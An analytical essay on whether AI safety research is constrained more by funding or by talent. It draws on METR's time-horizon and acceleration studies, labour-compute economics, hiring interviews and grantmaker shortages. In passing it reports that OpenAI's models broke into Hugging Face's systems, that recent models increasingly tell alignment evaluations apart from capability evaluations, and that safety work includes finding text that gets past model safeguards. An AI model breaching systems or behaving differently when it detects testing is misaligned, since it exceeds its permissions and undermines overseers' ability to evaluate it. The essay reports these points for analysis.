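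The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon's length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks where METR could only estimate the human time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But people differ a lot in speed, and a systematic error as large as those differences would change the horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours.

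Models have improved most at work that a computer can check. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster, and the result can be measured by timing the code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

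METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that pass automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, a 40-hour task on the benchmark scale would correspond to little more than an hour of ordinary work at the company.

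METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

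The evaluation result matters a lot to safety donors, who pay METR and similar groups to design evaluations, but it may not hold for long. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than the standard METR would set for designs it used. METR's staff are also demanding judges, and a less experienced group might have found a use for some of the designs.

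### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR's other November study examined Anthropic as a whole. During 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data, METR compared models by their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

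That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

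Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. A lasting change looks more likely once the newer internal models are included.

Most of the team estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence that METR could not publish, so readers who have only the public analysis can be fairly confident that progress sped up, but much less confident that its pace doubled.

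### How much of the gain came from AI

A company can also improve its models faster by hiring people or using more compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old rate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

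METR's finding about training compute leaves the question partly open. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that hiring or the compute used for experiments might also have grown faster. Researchers use experiment compute for smaller runs that test ideas before they train the final model. Agents also run on chips, so if a company gets faster research by giving its agents more chips, the speedup comes partly from compute.

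Better training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so they explain less of the change after October 2025.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If people did the other 74% at their old pace, Claude's share would raise total output by about 35%. But people also use Claude on projects they lead, so the share is a poor guide to overall speed. The estimate also warrants caution because Anthropic's own models rated the work. METR had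 criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a no.

Individual researchers report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Read literally, that is well above the fourfold gain that Anthropic suggested earlier in 2026, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered very unlikely. It defines a fourfold gain as one that is as useful as letting employees do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic's engineers also contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

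Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The developers who declined may well have been the ones AI helps most, so METR thought its estimate of the gain from AI was probably too low.

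### Exchanging labour for compute

Researchers could be working ten times faster while their company's models improve only twice as fast, because they still need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026) worked through the numbers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* without having seen the unredacted assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each accounted for half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this algorithmic speedup.

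Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times faster therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, which Cotra thinks raises the multiple to about 10 today.

A donor can use the same kind of model, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, to see what cheaper labour is worth:

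**output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45**

The exponents are only an illustration. They give labour slightly more weight than Cotra's model, which in effect sets both at 0.5. With these exponents, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.55%, and the best budget split is always 55% labour and 45% compute. "Labour" here means effective labour, the useful work that people and AI agents do together. If its price halves, the team can buy twice as much of it and the same amount of compute. Output is then multiplied by 2^0.55, a gain of about 46%. With equal exponents, the gain is 41%.

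The formula assumes that a team short of compute can make up for it with more labour. Suppose instead that every experiment needs a fixed amount of each. A $1 million budget might pay for $550,000 of labour and $450,000 of compute. After the price of labour halves, the same experiments cost $725,000, so the full budget buys 38% more of them. But the team also needs more compute to run them, and if it can't get any, the extra labour doesn't raise output.

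| Price of effective labour | Labour can replace compute | Fixed proportions, more compute for sale | Fixed proportions, no more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | +46% | +38% | 0% |
| One tenth | +255% | +98% | 0% |
| Free | no limit | +122% | 0% |

If the price of labour falls modestly, the team's ability to buy more compute matters most, but if it falls very far, how well labour can replace compute matters too. Davidson thinks METR's assessment counts against the most extreme view, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The assessment doesn't rule out the view that compute will eventually limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reached opposite answers depending on how it measured compute.

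Safety research projects differ in how far labour can substitute for compute. A team that writes test scenarios and runs them through an API can save compute by putting more labour into choosing good scenarios and running fewer of them. A team that needs to train a large model several times can't save much compute that way.

The 46% gain also depends on all labour getting cheaper, including supervision. If agents can do only half of the labour, and the price of the other half stays the same, the gain falls to about 21%.

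### What a safety nonprofit can hand over

Much of safety research consists of tasks whose results someone can check quickly, but deciding what to study and what the results mean usually takes judgement.

| Task | How to check the result |
|---|---|
| Finding text that gets past a model's safeguards | Send the text to the model and see whether it complies |
| Writing software to run an evaluation | Run automatic tests, then review the code |
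| Finding a hidden behaviour that researchers planted in a model | Compare the answer with what they planted |
| Repeating a published experiment | Compare the numbers |
| Designing an evaluation | Ask experienced evaluators whether it measures the right thing |
| Explaining a pattern inside a model | Run more experiments and consider other explanations |
| Assessing a company's argument that its model is safe | Have experts look for gaps in the reasoning |
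| Advising a government on a licensing law | Ask people with policy experience, then wait years for the outcome |

Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, whose work appears in METR's *Notes*, had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations, though people still had to decide what was worth studying. The researchers found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of evaluation apart, often because an environment looks fake. An agent can search thousands of transcripts for such clues, and a researcher can test a suspected clue by removing it and rerunning the evaluation.

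Checking can easily cost more than the AI labour itself:

**cost of a usable result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that are usable**

If a researcher's time costs $200 an hour, a task that takes them eight hours costs $1,600. Suppose an agent's attempt at the same task costs $100, as in the earlier 200-step example, and half the attempts are usable. If software checks the attempts for almost nothing, a usable result costs about $200. If a researcher spends two hours checking each attempt, it costs $1,000. If checking takes six hours, it costs $2,600, so it is cheaper for the researcher to do the task without the agent.

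This limits how far money can replace hiring. A researcher-year at METR costs $653,000, which would buy about 6,500 of these attempts. If each attempt took two hours to check, checking them all would take more than six people working full time for a year. A donor who gives an existing team a large token budget can therefore get much more research out of it when tests are automatic. Otherwise, the team will soon run out of time to read what the agents produce. This fits hiring managers' view that automation raises demand for senior people.

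### Whether companies gain more

If effective labour became equally cheap for everyone, a nonprofit and a frontier company would both produce 46% more under the formula, so the ratio between their outputs would stay the same. But frontier companies can use their best models before anyone else, and they run them on their own chips instead of paying API prices. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do.

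Suppose the price of effective labour falls to one tenth for a company but only to half for a nonprofit. The company's output rises to about 3.5 times its old level and the nonprofit's to about 1.5 times, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 2.4. If experiments need fixed amounts of labour and compute, a company with spare chips can gain, but a nonprofit that cannot rent chips gains nothing. The company decides how much of its extra output, if any, is safety research.

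Outside evaluators need to keep up with a company's models, even if they don't match its output. If Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, they advance as much during a six-month study as they used to in more than 11 months. An evaluator whose output has risen by 46% would then do about 23% less research for each step in the models' abilities, and its donors would have to increase its budget by about 30% to make up the difference. If the true acceleration is only 1.3, the lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it, the same evaluator would do more research per step than before without any extra money.

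## What hiring managers, funders and field leaders say is scarce

An evaluator whose donors increase its budget by 30% still has to find staff for the extra work. Many people who hire and fund AI safety researchers say that hiring is now harder than raising the money. They know things that pay records don't include, such as how many candidates failed a work test and which proposals nobody had time to read. They also have a stake in what donors believe, since training programmes benefit from a perceived shortage of talent and charities from a perceived shortage of money.

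### Effective altruists and the "talent gap"

The argument began before the AI boom, among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of the first AI safety researchers and donors were effective altruists. Early effective altruists often took well-paid jobs to donate more. But in 2015, the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued that many of the best causes now needed able people more than money, partly because a few very rich donors had promised large sums.

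Many readers applied for jobs and did not get one. In 2019, an anonymous applicant described a year of rejections from effective altruist organisations. By then, 80,000 Hours had warned that people were misreading the phrase "talent gap". An organisation could badly need one person with rare skills while turning away hundreds of capable generalists.

In 2022, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and several colleagues started a fund that planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and AI was one of its main interests. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund collapsed, after some people had already left their jobs to start safety projects. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, asked for donations because it could not fund every good application. It was also short of grantmakers. *Talent Constraints in AI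 Safety* cites a 2023 post by Asya Bergal, who had chaired the fund, about its lack of capacity and the rapid turnover of its managers.

The collapse may have contributed to the current shortage of people. An experienced engineer with a mortgage has good reason to hesitate before joining a field whose funding once disappeared very suddenly.

### Too few people to supervise the rest

The most detailed account of hiring comes from the MATS fellowship programme. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at nonprofits, think tanks, AI companies and government bodies, mostly on technical safety.

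Technical groups told Teichman that they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. A senior researcher can guide only a few people before the guidance gets worse, so hiring quickly can overwhelm a group's existing staff. Most groups therefore looked for people who could work almost independently from the start. Some larger organisations had room to grow but were held back by internal limits on headcount rather than a shortage of money or people.

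Managers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's word, because a bad hire takes up so much of a supervisor's time. One complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". This reliance on connections makes it hard for a good researcher without them to get hired. Fellowships help by letting mentors watch someone work, but managers said three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

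Some managers nevertheless wanted shorter trials of about four weeks, which could screen four to five times as many people. Candidates would finish less research, and a senior person would have to judge each one. Short trials save supervision time only if managers can reject most candidates quickly.

AI tools were making senior people more valuable. Experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed a program badly and tell it what to change, whereas juniors often accept the code and someone else has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, but if they stop hiring juniors, they will have fewer people who can become supervisors.

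In the interviews, most technical groups wanted people who run experiments quickly within an established research programme, but a majority expected people who devise new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. MATS had not formally checked the predictions in its similar 2024 report, though it told a reader who asked that they were "directionally correct". The managers' account of whom they currently struggle to hire deserves more weight than their forecast.

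Teichman's report summarizes interviewees' impressions without counting how many held each view. MATS chose the interviewees and asks for donations at the end of the report. But MATS mainly trains newcomers, so it had little to gain from reporting that employers cannot absorb the newcomers they already have, which makes that finding more believable.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on about three years of public posts on hiring, reached much the same conclusion about senior researchers in spring 2026. It is only partly independent evidence because, outside the part on grantmaking, it relies heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. It adds that research managers are especially hard to find. They don't need to be outstanding researchers, so a group might recruit them from outside AI safety.

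For governance, the review found "close to zero" public information about what organisations need, and the best public source was from 2023. Newer, unpublished data suggested demand for people who understand both the technology and policy, and for experienced political operators. Teichman's few governance interviewees said that technically strong candidates often didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. That is plausible, but nobody has published enough evidence to show that governance groups lack people more than money.

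An organisation can have hundreds of applicants for an operations job and still be unable to hire. According to the review, applicants tend to be either committed but inexperienced or experienced but new to the cause, and an organisation without a good head of operations may have to postpone hiring several researchers. Readers of the review doubted that suitable candidates were so rare. One pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of experienced organisers, and suggested that AI safety groups were looking in the wrong places.

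Hiring practices probably account for part of the shortage. One safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. A senior applicant elsewhere went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. An organisation that takes eight months to choose will lose some of its best candidates to faster employers, however much it pays.

### METR's money and its vacancies

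Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could already raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage of people. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider article, METR had 35 staff and wanted to be many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the group could study, particularly about how models reason internally.

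METR's fundraising supports Barnes's claim about money. METR was still seeking about $5 million for each of three main areas of work in 2026, according to its *november 2025 progress report* (2025). By October 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million of contributions in all of 2024, according to a CNBC story summarised by Simplify, a jobs site. At the earlier estimate of $653,000 per researcher-year, 35 people would cost about $23 million a year, so the commitments would pay for a staff of that size for about three years, or about a year and a half if METR doubled in size.

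Another $1 million would therefore do little to speed up METR's hiring, although it would help METR offer people secure jobs.

Some of METR's recruits come from groups that donors also support. METR's staff list in November 2026 included Ajeya Cotra, who used to make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist in 2024. Both may well do more good at METR, but hires like these can leave a gap at a funder or another nonprofit.

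Evaluators also need people whom the public will trust to be independent, which leaves fewer candidates. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small, and that former company staff are well placed to judge what models can do. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with ties to a frontier company would have very few experienced candidates.

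A few people give up company jobs for this work. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR and argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that more company employees might follow if governments set clear rules for outside audits, even though METR has no shares to offer. If Painter is right, a law that gave evaluators authority could help METR recruit without raising its pay.

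Other testers complained of too little time and access. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. More staff would be of limited use to such a group. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testing periods are short, access is limited and tests are expensive because companies give access voluntarily.

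Money was a more obvious obstacle for Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp. A client wanted a harder cybersecurity test, in which models must find serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1–2 million, the same as one and a half to three researcher-years at METR. METR gets free tokens from AI companies, so its leaders probably notice the cost of compute less than other testers do.

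### What leaders agreed on in February

The claim that AI safety lacks talent rather than funding got wider attention after the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism for leaders of work on risks to humanity's survival. The organisers listed the talent shortage as an area of broad agreement after reading memos that attendees had written for the event. They also surveyed attendees in February, and 59 let them publish their answers. The survey didn't ask whether money or talent was scarcer, so there is no measure of how many attendees agreed or how strongly.

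One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of beliefs, highlighted memos by some of the best-known people in that group, and presented the results as what leaders in the field think. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on these risks. An organiser accepted that the event had selected people for their views, but said this seemed fair for a meeting about existential risk. The organiser added that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic thought the summit was too large for all its attendees to count as leaders, and named groups with other views, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

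The critics were mainly concerned with which AI risks the attendees took most seriously, but the choice of guests matters at least as much for claims about money. Leaders of established organisations have usually found a funder, and people whose projects closed for lack of money, or never started, are much less likely to be invited. Leaders at such a meeting will therefore tend to talk more about unfilled jobs than about missing grants.

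The survey asked which kinds of work deserved significantly more resources, and each person could choose up to three. The most popular answers were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy directed at companies, and relations between China and the US. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. "Resources" could mean people or money, so the answers don't show which was scarcer. They do suggest that the best-documented shortage, of senior technical researchers, was not in an area where most attendees wanted the field to grow.

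### Why donated money waits for grantmakers

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving wrote in its May 2026 hiring post that a new grantmaker might plausibly direct more than $100 million in the first year. At its more cautious figure of $30 million, directing $1 billion a year would take about 33 grantmakers, at least half of the total Hazell estimated.

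The post describes a funder that had trouble hiring even a few staff. It had extended its application deadline because too few people applied, and it often hired fewer people per round than it had planned. It had also closed an open call for proposals so that staff could design new organisations and look for founders.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports some reasons a governance grantmaker gave for the difficulty of hiring grantmakers. A senior person who takes the job usually has to leave other important safety work. Experienced people from outside the field often don't share the funder's aims, so funders tend to hire committed young people and train them. That limits how fast a funder can grow. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. Growing much faster could lower the quality of decisions, though the review offers this only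 as a guess.

In his reply to the hiring post, Scott Alexander said that thousands of able people answer appeals like it and get rejected, so he no longer urged friends to apply. Hazell had once told him that grantmakers needed about six years of work experience.

He then posed a dilemma about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker. If a month or two of investigation by temporary grantmakers is good enough, Coefficient Giving could do the same and spend its money. If it isn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

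Luke Muehlhauser disagreed with Hazell about experience. Several people on his own team had joined straight from university or soon afterwards and had moved a lot of money within 18 months. Another reader pointed out that they had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. But Muehlhauser could hire only a limited number of beginners before he needed more experienced managers, so Coefficient Giving had the same problem as the research groups it funds.

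He also gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving admires might still be short of money. The right-hand column of the table shows what would solve each problem.

| Why a good group still lacks money | What would help |
|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of funders, and other funders have less to give | More money from other donors |
| Its extra work would do good, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard | A lower standard, or a donor who values the work more |
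| It found a use for more money soon after its last grant | More grantmakers |
| Its request is waiting in the queue | More grantmakers |

More grantmakers would solve only two of the four problems. A group with either of the other two is short of money in the ordinary sense, and a donor who disagrees with Coefficient Giving's judgement can help it immediately. Alexander had said that METR, Palisade, Apollo, MATS and Tarbell could use another $10 million. By October METR had $71 million in commitments, so it was no longer a good example.

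Muehlhauser partly avoided the dilemma because he wanted new staff mainly to recruit founders, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications. He also had private information that made him doubt some of the smaller fund's grants. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving share its reasons for not funding particular groups. This would take little effort and could save other funders from repeating an investigation, but it might reveal things grantees had said in confidence.

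### Where money is still short

The case that money is scarce is strongest for political advocacy, because the largest funder cannot legally pay for much of it. Good Ventures, which provides most of Coefficient Giving's money for AI, is a private foundation. US law forbids private foundations to fund election campaigns and severely restricts their support for lobbying. Individuals can give to groups that lobby, but they usually can't deduct the gift from their taxable income. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, giving $1 million to a research charity costs $650,000, while giving $1 million to a lobbying group costs the full amount. The lobbying group would have to do about 54% more good per dollar it receives to be an equally good use of the donor's money.

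Donors also face considerable uncertainty about what lobbying achieves. The grantmaker who spoke to the review's author thought even experienced advocates learn little about which of their actions worked, because results take years and have many causes. This makes it hard to show whether an advocacy group could use another $1 million well, so a funder that wants measurable results may give advocacy less than it deserves.

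Other work lacks money because large funders avoid it. More than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety probably comes through Coefficient Giving, so a group outside its interests has lost its best chance of a grant. In early 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many right-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could suffer, and think tanks outside the US that didn't want to appear to be under an American funder's influence. Good Ventures may have had good reasons in each case, but these groups can have qualified staff and still lack money, even while METR has vacancies.

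Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. If money were plentiful everywhere, someone would already have funded those projects and the difference would have disappeared. Coefficient Giving chooses the projects and has an interest in attracting other donors, but it is also in effect admitting that its largest partner leaves better opportunities unfunded.

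Donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees may not close these gaps. These employees could prefer to fund technical research like their company's, and few may want to pay for a campaign to restrict the company. Some of the company's critics would refuse the money. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier companies.

Advocacy also needs people with policy experience, which is scarce, but it can use money in ways that research can't. A campaign can buy polls and advertising or hire an established lobbying firm without first training anybody in AI safety.

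### Whether higher pay would find the people

When an employer says it can't find people, it usually means at the pay it offers. To match Anthropic's average pay of about $1.28 million per employee, including shares, METR would need about $50 million a year for 35 people, counting compute and overheads. At that rate, its $71 million would run out in about 17 months. So METR could have all the money it can use at its present salaries and still hire faster with several times as much.

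METR might instead offer more only to new recruits, but colleagues who do the same work would soon expect the same salary. Suppose it raises everybody's pay. Then, for a small increase in staff,

**cost of one more hire ≈ salary × (1 + 1 ÷ elasticity of supply)**

The elasticity here is for the supply of suitable people willing to work for METR, not for the whole market. At the midpoint salary of $394,000, one more hire costs $788,000 before benefits if the elasticity is 1, because half of that goes to raises for existing staff. If the elasticity is 3, the hire costs $525,000. A manager may reasonably leave a job vacant at $788,000 and describe the problem as a lack of talent.

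Low salary offers seem unlikely to explain the grantmaker shortage, given what Coefficient Giving says a grantmaker is worth. An extra $300,000 a year is 1% of the $30 million that a new grantmaker would direct, so the funder would have good reason to pay it if that were enough to persuade a good candidate. It may fear that higher pay would upset its other staff or attract people who care mainly about the money. Or the people it wants may already be running safety organisations and be unwilling to leave for any likely salary.

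Hiring records could distinguish a shortage that pay would fix from one that it wouldn't.

| What to look at | If pay is too low | If there are too few suitable people |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Strong candidates often decline and take better-paid jobs | Few candidates are good enough to get an offer |
| Applications after a pay rise | More applicants pass the work test | More people apply, but about as many pass |
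| New staff after a pay rise | Many come from companies or other fields | Most come from other safety groups |

The available testimony fits both explanations. Coefficient Giving says that strong candidates sometimes turn it down, which suggests that pay is a problem, although it doesn't give their reasons. The operations jobs with hundreds of applicants and almost nobody suitable suggest that it isn't. So do the technical groups that turn juniors away because nobody has time to supervise them, since higher pay for juniors would only attract more applicants. Higher pay for supervisors is more promising because many people who could do that job already work at frontier companies, but they also have the most valuable shares to give up.

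METR raised its pay scale by about 11% between November 2025 and March 2026, so it could use its records to compare how many applicants passed its work test before and after the raise. The comparison would be imperfect because METR also became much better known in 2026 and worry about AI grew.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. A group of nonprofits could advertise similar jobs, randomly choose which adverts show a 25% higher salary, and then pay the higher salary to everyone they hire. They would need to count only the applicants who pass the work test, since a higher salary will attract more applications in any case. They should also record where each recruit worked before. If most of the extra recruits came from Redwood or the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofits would have filled their vacancies, but the field would have gained hardly any researchers.
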